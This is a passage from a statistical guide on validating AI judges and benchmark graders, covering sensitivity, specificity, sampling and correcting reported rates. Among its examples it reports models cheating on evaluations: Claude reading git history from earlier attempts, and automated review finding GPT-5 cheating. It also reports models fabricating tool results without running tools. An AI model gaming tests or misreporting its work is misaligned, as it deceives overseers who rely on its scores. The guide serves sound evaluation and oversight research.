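| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5.6% | 63.4% | 29.4% |

Each row covers 306 traces, except o3-mini's, which covers 35. Gemini ran no tool in 94% of its traces, and in about half it made up a result. The heuristic passed many of these answers because they mentioned the right city or event.

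Gurram also had three people label 100 traces. The heuristic agreed with them no better than chance (a kappa of −0.01), and the three judges had kappas of 0.27, 0.37 and 0.54. The validator's kappa was only 0.53, no better than the best judge's. The problem was the human labels, because the annotators had seen the same uninformative references as the judges. When Gurram checked the 18 cases in which the annotators disagreed with the validator, the recomputed tool results supported the validator in 16 and the annotators in none, and the other two were ambiguous.

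In eight of the 18, the model had run no tool but described a plausible result. In four, it had correctly refused an action such as booking an occupied slot, and the annotators had marked it wrong because the reference assumed the action went ahead. If their labels had been the reference standard, the validator's sensitivity would have appeared to be 59%. The annotators agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.88), so their level of agreement did not reveal these errors. The check somewhat favours the validator because it relied on the same recomputed results, and it would have missed mistakes that the validator and the annotators shared.

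A weak grader can also hide the effect of an experiment. Gurram took tasks that models had already attempted and reran them with one wrong input in the first tool call, such as a different city. The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5% according to the validator, but by only 2.5 percentage points according to the three judges. According to the heuristic, it fell by 3.2 points.

Gemini's 5.6% probably reflects what it did accurately, but it is a poor measure of its ability. The model tended to write a tool call and a final answer together, and the software running it took the answer and stopped before the tool could run. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 28.2% to 54.5% in a rerun that showed it the format of each tool's inputs. An evaluation can therefore miss an ability even with a perfect grader, just as an audit can miss a behaviour that the auditor never brings out.

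Anthropic advises developers to grade what an agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents often find valid routes nobody anticipated. The validator does check the steps, which makes sense for many of these tasks. Looking up the weather, for example, changes nothing, so the tool calls are the best evidence that the model found the temperature instead of guessing it. This approach needs tools whose results someone can reproduce later, which rules out many live websites.

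### Hidden tests

Coding benchmarks usually run the model's code against tests that the model has not seen. In SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a bug report from a real open-source project and changes the code to fix the bug. The change passes if the tests that failed before now pass and no other tests break.

For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation nonprofit METR had four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, review 296 patches from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. Depending on the model, they would have accepted about a third to a half of the patches that passed the SWE-bench tests.

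The maintainers' decisions were noisy, though. When they reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, they approved only 68%. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68% to allow for this, and found that about half the passing patches would still be rejected. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good patch from a model as one from a person, and that they never approve a bad one. The models also had only one attempt, while human programmers normally revise their work after a review.

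Some of these rejected patches did not fix the bug or broke other code, so they are false positives whatever the evaluation is meant to measure. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's style. These are false positives if the evaluation is meant to measure whether a model can replace a programmer, but not if it is meant to measure whether a model can write working code for an attack.

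METR also looked for the opposite error and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for one of 27 issues. It calls this a false-negative rate of 3.7%, but the figure is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the share of valid patches that the tests rejected. The sample is also small, and the benchmark's developers had already used human reviewers to screen out tests that would reject valid patches.

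The next benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, was worse. OpenAI had recommended it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, and the best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of those tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27% of the benchmark). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each suspicious task and found 249 broken (34%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The true figure may be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

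Some of the faults cause false negatives. Overly strict tests require code details that are not in the instructions, and incomplete or misleading instructions leave the model to guess what the tests require. Tests with low coverage cause false positives because they check too little of the requested feature. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, but the agents' review did so in only 4.1%. Tests that are too easy to pass may be harder to notice because nothing visibly goes wrong.

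If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Many of these passes could come from weak tests, and others from lucky guesses or memory of the original fix. Discarding the broken tasks could therefore raise or lower a score.

Estimates of how many tasks are faulty can also be badly wrong. Epoch AI, a research organisation, was confident that only 5% to 10% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, but OpenAI later concluded that the benchmark no longer meaningfully measured coding ability.

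### Answer keys

An answer key works well when a question has one correct answer and the grader accepts every reasonable way of writing it. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce scientific results. According to Anthropic, one of its researchers then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because the key contained more decimal places. Some tasks were ambiguous, and others involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After the researcher fixed these problems and gave the model a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%. Some of the 53-point gain may have come from the new setup rather than the grading.

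Sometimes the answer key is wrong. Gurram found that the stored list of expected tool calls contradicted the question in 360 of 945 tasks, often because the program that generated the tasks had picked a new random value instead of reusing the one in the question. Scoring the models against those lists would have cut their overall accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%. METR made a similar mistake in some of its tasks, where it told models to reach a certain score but gave credit only for exceeding it. As a result, models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored the target.

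Even a few wrong answers limit what a benchmark can measure near the top of the scale. METR (2026) considers how to find the longest tasks that a model completes 99% of the time. If 2% of the tasks are broken, even a perfect model scores at most 98%, so no model appears to reach 99% at any task length. Measuring 99% reliability therefore requires the share of wrong labels to be far below 1%.

Tao and Yin (2026) took more care than most in *When Tools Silently Lie*, which tested whether data-analysis agents notice corrupted tool results. They checked their reference answers with two separate programs, corrected some values, added ties missing from the key and dropped two ambiguous questions. Their scorer looked for the agent's final answer, since a response can mention the right figure and then reject it. They developed the scorer using 360 human-labelled transcripts, froze it, and then tested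 it on 200 transcripts from different tasks, where it agreed with people about task success 96% of the time. Freezing it first matters because a scorer will look too accurate on the examples used to fix it. The 96% figure doesn't separate failures marked as successes from successes marked as failures.

An easier check is to write a correct solution to each task and confirm that it passes. Anthropic recommends this, and warns that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. Developers testing for dangerous abilities may be slow to investigate a score of zero, because it is the result they hoped for.

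One passing solution shows only that the grader recognises one correct form. Several correct solutions in different styles would give a rough idea of its sensitivity. Deliberately wrong solutions, such as an empty answer or a patch that handles only the example in the bug report, would give a rough idea of its specificity. These wrong solutions serve the same purpose as planted-behaviour models and have the same weakness, since real mistakes may be subtler than invented ones.

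### An expert's reading against a rubric

Research plans and legal opinions have no test suite, so an expert has to read them, usually with a rubric that lists what a good answer contains. The expert can miss an error that the rubric does not list, and can give too little credit to a good approach that the rubric's author did not think of.

Experts also can't see everything by reading. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,105 changes that coding agents had proposed to make software run faster. Maintainers accepted or rejected them quickly, mostly without giving a reason. When the researchers ran the rejected changes, most did not deliver the claimed improvement. This supports many of the rejections but doesn't show how many accepted changes worked. In 306 cases, the person operating the agent also approved its change. They approved 209 of these within an hour, and 97% of the fast approvals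 had no written comment from a person. Anyone who used acceptance as the reference for faster code would often be relying on a decision made without measurement.

When a language model applies the rubric in place of the expert, the expert's scores become the reference for validating it. The comparison has to go criterion by criterion, because errors can cancel out in a total. Suppose an answer meets six of a rubric's ten criteria. A grader that wrongly credits two of the unmet criteria and overlooks two of the met ones also gives it six, despite being wrong on four of the ten. The Rwandan health study compared judges with clinicians criterion by criterion.

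Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each criterion and letting it reply "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. The team then has to choose how to count those replies. In a test for a dangerous ability, counting them as failures would miss any successes among them, so an expert should read them. More specific criteria probably help too, as they did for judges of harmful responses. A reference answer helps most when the expert has confirmed it is correct.

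### Credit for cheating

A model can pass a test without doing the task. In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history, which still contained work from earlier attempts. A grader that checks only the final code can't detect this, however good its tests are.

Finding such cases requires reading the transcript, so cheating becomes a target behaviour whose detection has its own error rates. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating. This shows that the method can find cheating, but not how much it misses. Gurram compared a simple rule with a language-model judge on a related problem, models that report tool results without running any tool. Measured against the judge, the rule had a precision of 96% and a sensitivity of 66%. The rule flagged between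 0% and 42.5% of traces, depending on the model, and the true rates are probably higher. People have not yet labelled these cases, so the judge's mistakes affect the precision and sensitivity figures.

A team that finds a pass involving cheating still has to decide how to score it. Counting it as a success gives credit for an ability the model did not use. Counting it as a failure is reasonable for a leaderboard, but in a test for a dangerous ability it could be a false negative, because the model might have completed the task honestly without the shortcut. The best solution is to remove the shortcut and run the task again. Until then, the team can report the score both ways. In a cybersecurity test, the cheating itself may be evidence of the ability being tested, for example if the model broke into the machine that held the answers.

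### When models match the experts

An expert's labels are a good reference only while the expert is more reliable than the model. Suppose an expert is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions. A model that is always right would agree with the expert only 90% of the time. One that is right 95% of the time would agree about 86% of the time if its mistakes were unrelated to the expert's. A model that copied the expert, mistakes included, would agree 100% of the time and look like the best of the three.

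In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's latest evaluations of abilities that bear on AI research, and conclude that these abilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR had earlier found that the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's update adds tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. A program can still score a long coding task, for example by measuring how fast the code runs, because that doesn't require anyone who could have written the code.

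People still have to establish how hard a task is, which is becoming expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

Models' ability is much harder to measure on work that no program can score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and cautions that progress in other skills may not have sped up as much. METR's update includes some tasks that depend on judgement, and Newsroom America describes two on which models did poorly. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

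The first result is fairly convincing, because METR's staff design evaluations for a living and found none they could use. It would be harder to interpret if the models had done better, because staff might reject a good but unfamiliar design or approve one with a flaw they couldn't see. Testing the proposed evaluations on models with known abilities would give a firmer reference than staff opinion, though it would take longer.

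Another way to test judgement is to insert a subtle error into a sound research paper and ask the model to review it. The team that inserts the error knows what it changed, so the reference doesn't depend on experts being able to find the error. Someone would still need to check any other objections the model raises against data or a calculation, as Gurram did when the annotators and the validator disagreed. Philosophical arguments rarely allow such a check, so if human scores are the reference, a model will lose marks for noticing a flaw that the human scorers missed.

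## Choosing the sample and estimating sensitivity and specificity

A badly chosen sample can distort sensitivity and specificity even if every label is correct. The basic steps are the same for a judge of sycophancy and a grader of coding tasks. The team draws cases from the material the tool will face, labels them using the reference standard, sorts them into a two-by-two table, and calculates sensitivity and specificity with an uncertainty interval around each.

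### Drawing the cases

If a judge will score Petri transcripts from a new model, it should be validated on Petri transcripts from that model or very similar ones. *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets* (Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues, 2022) gives similar advice for AI systems that read medical scans, recommending test cases taken consecutively or at random from several hospitals. For a judge that will score many models, the equivalent is a random sample of transcripts from several of them.

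A random sample is inefficient when the behaviour is rare. If 4% of transcripts show it, 500 random transcripts contain only about 20 positives. Chalkidou and colleagues suggest including every patient with the disease from a consecutive series and a random selection of those without it. A team that hasn't read its transcripts doesn't know which ones are positive, so it has to enrich the sample using other information, such as the judge's score, a second judge's verdict or the results of a keyword search.

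Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, had the same problem with blood samples, because their reference test, which measured whether a sample neutralised the virus, was slow. They already had results from three quicker tests on 4,185 people, of whom 432 were positive on at least one. They ran the slow test on 430 of those 432 and on 426 of the other 3,753. Each of those 426 people represented about nine people, so the researchers weighted the results accordingly.

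The team should record each case's probability of selection when it draws the sample, because each case's weight in the estimates is 1 divided by that probability. Using several tools to find likely positives helps the sample include cases that the judge under test missed. Transcripts from a planted-behaviour model have no selection probability, because they were never part of the material the judge will face. They can still be useful, but the team should report the judge's sensitivity on them separately.

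### The bias from labelling only flagged cases

Labelling only the cases a judge flagged gives its precision but not its sensitivity, because nobody has checked the unflagged cases for misses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* took this approach with the judge that filtered its responses. Labelling some unflagged cases as well makes it possible to estimate sensitivity, but only if the calculation accounts for how few of them were labelled.

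Suppose a judge flags 500 of 10,000 transcripts. The team labels all 500 and finds that 300 show the behaviour. It also labels a random 500 of the 9,500 unflagged transcripts and finds 5 that show it. Each transcript in this random sample represents 19 unflagged transcripts, so the judge missed an estimated 95 in total.

| | Flagged (all labelled) | Unflagged (labelled) | Unflagged (estimate for all) |
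|---|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour present** | 300 | 5 | 95 |
| **Behaviour absent** | 200 | 495 | 9,405 |
| **Total** | 500 | 500 | 9,500 |

With the weighted counts, sensitivity is 76% (300 ÷ 395) and specificity is 98% (9,405 ÷ 9,605). The raw counts of labelled transcripts would give a sensitivity of 98% (300 ÷ 305) and a specificity of 71% (495 ÷ 695). Using them would hide the fact that the judge misses about a quarter of cases, and would greatly exaggerate how often it raises false alarms.

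Medical researchers call this verification bias, and the weighting is the Begg and Greenes correction. In words, the corrected sensitivity is:

sensitivity = (flagged × share of flagged that are real) ÷ [(flagged × share of flagged that are real) + (unflagged × share of unflagged that are real)]

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example of a cancer scan in which most patients with abnormal results have a biopsy, but only a tenth of those with normal results do. The uncorrected estimates are 91% sensitivity and 58% specificity. Correcting for verification bias changes them to 57% and 91%.

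The correction assumes that, among transcripts with the same verdict, those with the behaviour are as likely to be chosen for labelling as those without it. If someone picks unflagged transcripts because they look suspicious, the sample will contain too many misses, and multiplying them by 19 will make the judge look worse than it is. Labellers also have to read unflagged transcripts as closely as flagged ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test (here, the labelling) for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

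Even a correctly calculated sensitivity can be very uncertain, because it depends on a handful of misses. The 95% interval for 5 misses in 500 runs from about 0.4% to 2.3%, so the 9,500 unflagged transcripts could contain anywhere from 41 to 220 real cases. Even with 1,000 labels, the judge's sensitivity could be anywhere from 58% to 88%. Cronin and Vickers found a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because no woman with a negative result turned out to have the disease. If one had, the estimate would have been 70%.

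The same 500 labels give a more precise estimate if more of them go to the unflagged transcripts that are more likely to be misses. Suppose 1,500 of the unflagged transcripts have scores of 4 to 6, just below the threshold, and contain 80 of the 95 misses, while the other 8,000 have scores of 1 to 3 and contain 15. Labelling 250 from each group reduces the standard error of the estimated number of misses from about 41 to about 29, roughly the same reduction as doubling a random sample. Each miss found in the higher-scoring group then counts as 6 misses in the estimate, and each one found in the lower-scoring group counts as 32.

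*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that this kind of stratified sampling is unbiased even if the scores are poor, because people still assign every label. Poor scores only reduce the benefit. In a simulation with a rare category, *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) found that drawing 60 cases from each of ten score bands reduced the spread of the sensitivity estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

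The same approach can reduce the labelling of flagged cases when there are too many to read. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) checked automatic matches between photographs of faces. It sampled 10 matches from each of six score bands, then 20 more from each of the two bands nearest the cut-off, where most of the errors were expected. It then weighted each band by the number of matches in it.

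### Keeping tuning cases separate

Teams usually improve a judge by reading its mistakes and changing its prompt or threshold. They can't use the same cases to measure its accuracy, which is why Tao and Yin froze their scorer before testing it on new transcripts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) applies this rule even to informal changes, such as adjusting the wording after glancing at a few disagreements.

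Choosing the best of several prompts has a similar effect. Suppose 20 prompts, each with a true sensitivity of 80%, are tested on the same 30 positives. If their errors were independent, the best one would catch about 28 on average and appear to have a sensitivity of 92%. Similar prompts tend to make similar errors, so the real overestimate would usually be smaller.

The destiny-evidence guide to automated data extraction describes a way to tune a prompt without labelling everything at the start. The team develops the prompt on one batch and tests it on a fresh one. If the result isn't good enough, the team adds the fresh batch to the development set and draws another. Once the prompt is final, the team measures its accuracy on a last batch that it uses only once. If the prompt fails on that batch and the team tries again with another, the accuracy estimate will be biased upward somewhat,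 because the team would stop as soon as it got a lucky result.

All the transcripts from one scenario should go in the same set, either development or test. Chalkidou and colleagues describe a similar problem in cancer screening, where a patient's old scans may be in the development data and their new ones in the test set.

### How many cases are enough

Sensitivity is estimated only from the positives and specificity only from the negatives, so a large validation set can still give an imprecise estimate of either. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) reports 85% accuracy for a judge of merged code on 20 cases. Only four of the merges were unacceptable, and the judge accepted two of them, so its estimated specificity was 50%, with a 95% interval from 15% to 85%.

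Simple intervals, such as a rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, work badly on small samples. For 27 positives caught out of 30, the upper limit would be above 100%, and for 30 out of 30 the interval would have no width at all. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. For a rate p measured on n cases, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

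Arawjo recommends this method for a single yes-or-no rate and warns against bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data many times. In simulations with fewer than 100 items, these intervals were almost always too narrow.

| Positives caught | Measured sensitivity | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 27 of 30 | 90% | 74% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
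| 270 of 300 | 90% | 86% to 93% |

Ten times as many positives make the interval about a third as wide. With 30 positives, a team can't tell a judge that misses one case in four from a judge that misses one in thirty. The destiny-evidence guide calculates that a tool would have to get nearly 40 out of 40 right to rule out a true rate below 90%. These intervals apply to simple random samples. If the cases have unequal weights, the team has to estimate the uncertainty separately for each stratum, as with the 5 misses in 500.

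Specificity has to be very high when a behaviour is rare, so estimating it takes many more negatives. A judge with a true false-alarm rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 100 negatives (0.97¹⁰⁰), so that result doesn't rule out a rate of about 3%. As a rule of thumb, if a judge makes no errors in n cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. Ruling out a false-alarm rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 negatives with no false alarms.

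Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 human labels per condition when correcting average scores and comparing systems. Thirty would not be enough here, because 30 random transcripts would contain only one or two positives if the base rate were 5%.

The best balance of positives and negatives depends on how the sensitivity and specificity estimates will be used. For a team that wants to use them to correct a reported rate, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) suggests first labelling about ten positives and ten negatives to get rough error rates, then calculating the best split for the rest of the sample. When a behaviour is rare, specificity matters more because nearly every transcript is a negative. With a base rate of 5%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the paper's variance formula implies about ten negatives for every positive.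 A team that mainly wants to know how many cases the judge misses should look for more positives instead.

### A published validation with the wrong denominators

In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) tested whether three frontier models refused harmful requests in English and Hausa, and whether the tense of the request affected refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged all 1,440 responses, and two experts labelled 270 of them. The paper reports that the judge agreed with the experts on 234 of those 270, with a precision of 94.4%, a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%.

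The last two figures are shares of all 270 responses, so they correspond to 10 false alarms and 26 misses, which make up the 36 disagreements. The rest of the table can be calculated from the precision. If 10 false alarms were 5.6% of the judge's flags, it flagged about 177 responses, about 167 of them correctly. The other 67 agreements must be safe responses that it correctly passed.

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
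|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts: unsafe** | 167 | 26 | 193 |
| **Experts: safe** | 10 | 67 | 77 |

The false positive rate is therefore 10 ÷ 77, or 13.0%, and the false negative rate is 26 ÷ 193, or 13.5%. Because the precision is rounded, the number of correct flags could be as high as 170, but both rates would still be between 13% and 14%.

The false positive rate is the more misleading of the two figures, since most of these responses were unsafe and only 77 could have produced a false alarm. The judge wrongly flagged about one safe response in eight, although the paper concludes from the 3.7% that it is rarely too strict. If someone reused this judge on a model that gives unsafe responses only 5% of the time, they would expect about 35 false alarms in 1,000 responses from the published figure, but would get about 123 at the recalculated rate. The recalculated rate is also uncertain, with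 a 95% interval from 7% to 22%.

The table above gives a kappa of 0.692 between the judge and the experts, exactly the figure that Said and Sani report for agreement between the two experts. This may be a coincidence. If the figure really describes the judge, the paper doesn't report how well the experts agreed with each other.

### Sharing information across behaviours

Fully validating an evaluator for every behaviour takes a lot of labelling. The earlier example used 1,000 labelled transcripts for one behaviour. Repeating it for Petri's 38 scoring dimensions would take 38,000 transcripts, or more than 12,000 hours of work if two people each spent ten minutes on every transcript. Labelling the same transcript for several behaviours saves reading time, but a sample enriched for sycophancy may contain hardly any examples of self-preservation.

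To reduce labelling costs, researchers can label fewer cases of each behaviour and use partial pooling, which draws on data from all the behaviours for each estimate. It moves each behaviour's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when that behaviour has less data. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies partial pooling to repeated evaluations and contrasts it with complete pooling, which treats every group as having the same rate, and no pooling, which estimates each group separately.

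Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, use a standard form of the model for medical tests evaluated in several studies. Applied to behaviours, it is:

log odds of the sensitivity for behaviour j ~ normal(μ, σ)

The log odds of a rate p, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), can take any value, while p has to stay between 0 and 1. The average μ and the spread σ are estimated from the data along with the individual sensitivities. When σ is close to zero, the behaviours have nearly the same sensitivity and the estimates move almost all the way to the average, but they hardly move when σ is large. Specificity has its own average and spread.

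Suppose the average sensitivity is 90% and σ is 0.5, so that about two thirds of behaviours have sensitivities between 85% and 94%. If the evaluator caught 8 of 10 cases of a behaviour, the estimated sensitivity would be about 88%, because ten cases are weak evidence that the behaviour differs from the others. If it caught 80 of 100, the estimate would be about 83%.

The model assumes the behaviours are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data, the team has no reason to expect the judge to do better on one than on another. This is doubtful, because judges tend to do well on explicit refusals and badly on behaviours that require more inference. With the same average and spread, if the judge caught only 2 of 10 cases of a behaviour, the model would estimate its sensitivity for that behaviour at about 71%. In a full analysis, such an extreme result would increase the estimated spread,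 which would reduce the adjustment, but a serious weakness could still look moderate. The team should therefore report the raw counts next to the pooled estimates and collect more labels wherever the two are far apart.

Estimating how much results vary between behaviours also takes a fair number of behaviours. Gelman and Carpenter analysed a coronavirus antibody test with 13 studies of its specificity but only three of its sensitivity. When they allowed for large variation between studies, the 95% interval for the test's sensitivity ran from 6.5% to 100%. When they assumed that large variation was unlikely, the same data gave an interval from 62% to 96%, so the assumption produced the narrower range. A team that validates a judge on three behaviours and pools the results would face the same difficulty.

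Sorting behaviours into groups, such as explicit and subtle ones, makes exchangeability more plausible but leaves fewer behaviours in each group. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) describes a different way to estimate many quantities at once, which uses what the tasks have in common to make the estimates more precise. The estimates remain valid even if the tasks have little in common.

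### Clear-cut cases and repeated scenarios

Even a large sample gives misleading rates if its cases are easier than the ones the judge will evaluate. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. Einhauser and colleagues measured it by removing 241 of their 856 blood samples, those whose reference test results were neither clearly negative nor clearly positive. One commercial test's sensitivity rose from 85% to 96%, and their own test's rose from 89% to 98%. On the easier samples, the results closely matched the manufacturers' figures.

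The same could happen with the judge in the graded code reviews. Its sensitivity was 85% and its specificity was 90% when dropping the objection counted as sycophantic. If the team had kept only the clearest transcripts, where the model either approved the code outright or kept its objection in full, the judge would have caught 14 of the 15 outright approvals (93%) and passed 114 of the 120 transcripts where the model kept its objection (95%).

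Enrichment can also make a judge look more accurate than it is, because models with planted behaviours often produce blatant positives, and transcripts from unrelated scenarios make easy negatives. A sabotage judge will almost never flag a polite conversation about holiday plans, so thousands of them would produce a high specificity even if the judge often wrongly flagged tense conversations between an agent and its supervisor. Reporting the rates separately for clear and borderline cases lets readers whose material has a different mix reweight them.

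The mix of cases may also change with the base rate. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) say in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rarer. Similarly, a judge validated on models that misbehave often could miss a larger share of the misbehaviour in a model that misbehaves only occasionally and mildly.

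Repeated scenarios make a sample look larger than it is. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that attempts 20 tasks many times each. Counting every attempt as a separate task makes the standard error keep shrinking as attempts accumulate. But more attempts only improve the estimates for those 20 tasks, and the uncertainty from having so few tasks remains.

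A rough correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of transcripts per scenario and r is the correlation between the judge's results on transcripts from the same scenario. With ten positives from each of 30 scenarios and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 300 positives give about as much information as 55 independent ones. If the judge catches 270 of the 300, the interval for its sensitivity widens from 86%–93% to about 79%–96%. It is usually better to label one or two transcripts from each of many scenarios than ten from each of a few.

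### Choosing the threshold

All these rates apply to a single threshold on the judge's score, and Chalkidou and colleagues say the threshold should depend on how the tool will be used. The merge-conflict study treats accepting a bad merge as the fatal error because it would inflate every success rate the judge reports. In the study's main check against human labels, at a threshold of 0.5, the judge accepted no bad merges but recognised only 64.6% of the good ones. That trade-off may be reasonable for avoiding inflated success rates, but it would be a poor one for showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

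A team can make the choice explicit by deciding how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss. The best threshold is then the one with the lowest total cost:

total cost = (cost of a miss × number of misses) + (cost of a false alarm × number of false alarms)

The middle row of the table below comes from the 10,000 transcripts described earlier, and the other rows are made up. A false alarm counts as a loss of 1, which might represent the time it takes someone to read the transcript.

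| Flag scores of at least | Misses | False alarms | Total if a miss costs 1 | Total if a miss costs 5 | Total if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 900 | 935 | 1,075 | **1,600** |
| 7 | 95 | 200 | 295 | **675** | 2,100 |
| 9 | 190 | 30 | **220** | 980 | 3,830 |

Lowering the threshold from 9 to 7 catches 95 more cases but adds 170 false alarms, or about 1.8 for each extra case. Lowering it from 7 to 5 adds almost 12 false alarms for each extra case. A team that would read 20 harmless transcripts to find one more case of sabotage should choose a threshold of 5, and a team that would read only five should stop at 7.

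The best threshold also depends on the base rate. If the behaviour were a tenth as common, lowering the threshold from 7 to 5 would catch only about 6 more cases and still add roughly 700 false alarms, so a miss would have to be well over 100 times as bad as a false alarm to justify it. Youden's J doesn't account for the base rate or how bad each kind of error is, so the threshold with the highest J may be a bad choice for a rare behaviour.

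The team should choose the threshold on the tuning cases and then measure sensitivity and specificity at that threshold on the validation set. If another threshold looks better on the validation set, the team can switch to it, but will need fresh cases to measure its sensitivity and specificity.

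## Correcting a reported rate for the judge's errors

When a developer reports that a model was sycophantic in 10% of transcripts, the figure is usually the share that a judge flagged. That share includes the judge's false alarms and leaves out the cases the judge missed. A team that knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can estimate the true rate from the flagged share.

The flagged share is made up of true positives and false alarms:

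flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false alarms the judge would raise if the behaviour never occurred. The denominator is Youden's J, and dividing by it corrects for the judge's limited ability to tell transcripts that contain the behaviour from those that don't. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language models used as judges.

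Suppose a judge flags two behaviours equally often, in 1,000 of 10,000 transcripts each, but has different error rates for them.

| | Sycophancy | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99% |
| Flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Correct flags | 533 | 915 |
| False alarms | 467 | 85 |
| Missed cases | 133 | 610 |
| **Estimated true rate** | **6.7%** | **15.3%** |

After correction, sabotage is more than twice as common as sycophancy, although the reported rates are the same. The correction can also reverse a ranking. If the judge had flagged sycophancy in 12% of transcripts and sabotage in 8%, the corrected rates would be 9.3% for sycophancy and 11.9% for sabotage.

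The two estimates move in opposite directions because false alarms outnumber misses for only one of the two behaviours. False alarms and misses balance when the true rate equals (1 − specificity) ÷ [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)], which is 20% for sycophancy and 2.4% for sabotage. The judge overstates a behaviour's rate when the true rate is below that point and understates it when the true rate is above.

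### The interval and the labelling budget

The corrected rate is less certain than the flagged share, because the team has only estimated the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues combine three sources of uncertainty:

variance = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − T)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/n₀ + T² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/n₁] ÷ J²

F is the share of the n transcripts scored by the judge that it flagged, T is the corrected rate, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of labelled negatives and positives. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side of its centre. This interval would be too narrow in small samples, so Lee and colleagues first add one success and one failure to the counts behind sensitivity and specificity, and about two of each to the counts behind F. They also shift the interval's centre slightly.

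If the sycophancy judge's error rates are estimated from 400 negatives and 100 positives, the interval for the true rate runs from 3.5% to 9.4%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 9.4% to 10.6% and miss the true rate. About 87% of the variance comes from uncertainty in specificity, so running the judge on a million more transcripts would barely narrow the interval.

Lee and colleagues tested their interval in simulations of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 judged items and 200 labelled ones. The interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. The uncorrected interval almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate where the two kinds of error cancelled. They also tested their method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, but the intervals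 were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Their rule for dividing a labelling budget sets the number of negatives per positive at about:

(1 ÷ flagged share − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) ÷ (1 − sensitivity)]

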